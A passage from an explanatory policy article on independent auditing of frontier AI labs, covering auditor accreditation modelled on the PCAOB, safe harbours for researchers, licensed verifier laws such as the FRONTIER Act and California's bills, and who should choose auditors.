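An AAL grades the audit, not the company. An advertisement that mentioned only "AAL-2" would sound like a safety rating, even if the company had failed the audit. Auditors could prevent this by allowing companies to quote the level only together with the audit's conclusion.

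Under the proposal, an auditor would also state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when one of them stopped being true. This would have been useful for the Active Site trial, whose results describe models that the labs have since replaced. But labs change their models and safeguards often enough that many findings would lapse within weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want automatic monitoring between the deeper reviews. That requires permanent access, which few labs have offered.

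Many of the paper's authors work for organizations that would carry out such audits, including AVERI, METR, Apollo and Transluce, though according to the paper not every author endorses every claim. Demand for audits would benefit their employers, and would also benefit the public if somebody checked the quality of the auditors.

### Who audits the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Congress created the PCAOB after the Enron scandal showed that licensing alone was not enough, since Enron's auditor had been a licensed and respected firm.

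A further difficulty in AI is that the profession doesn't yet know what good practice is. Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. An accreditation body that prescribed particular tests in 2027 might still be enforcing them in 2030, long after newer models had made them obsolete.

A body that vets evaluators could safely start with their conduct, checking whether they disclose their funding, write down their plans before testing, keep full logs and report how much time they had. AEF-1 already covers some of this. To check competence, the body could plant flaws in a model and count how many each candidate found. Laboratories that test drinking water show their competence on prepared samples in much the same way, and the method would keep working as the models changed.

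Accreditation would mostly help organizations that the labs invite in. Researchers who test public products without permission risk losing their accounts or being sued for breaking the company's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for good-faith testing, provided the researchers follow established best practice. That condition is reasonable for an audit firm, but it could leave a lone academic exposed, because best practice is still being worked out and a company could argue that any unusual method falls outside it. A list of forbidden acts, such as publishing users' private data, would give researchers more certainty.

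These safe harbours would not obviously have helped the people OpenAI dismissed. They were employees with access to confidential information, so they would have needed whistleblower protection or a contract that allowed them to talk to assessors.

### Licensed verifiers

Legislators have begun to turn some of these ideas into law. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed in June 2025 that governments license "independent verification organizations" to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without public oversight, evaluators will depend on the labs for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff".

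Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026. Licensed verifiers are a key part of the bill. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills, one setting up a framework for verifiers and another creating a register of AI auditors. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards such a system, CNBC reports.

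Koivula and Tlaie write that the EU's Code of Practice requires independent assessments in certain situations, while NPR reports that European law only recommends them. Both can be right, because the Code applies only to companies that choose to sign it.

Anthropic backed both Californian bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. A lab can have good reasons to want a licensed verifier, including a single set of rules and a certificate to show customers and courts, so this support does not prove that the laws are weak, though campaigners may take it that way. OpenAI has said it would prefer a federal requirement.

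A better test of these laws is who chooses the verifier. If a lab can pick and pay any firm on the register, licensing will keep out the worst firms, but labs will have a strong incentive to look for the most lenient of the rest. The clearinghouse would prevent this by assigning the auditors, and legislators could add the same rule to a licensing law without creating a new federal agency. They would also have to decide what happens to a model that fails, since the audit is only advisory if the lab may release the model anyway.
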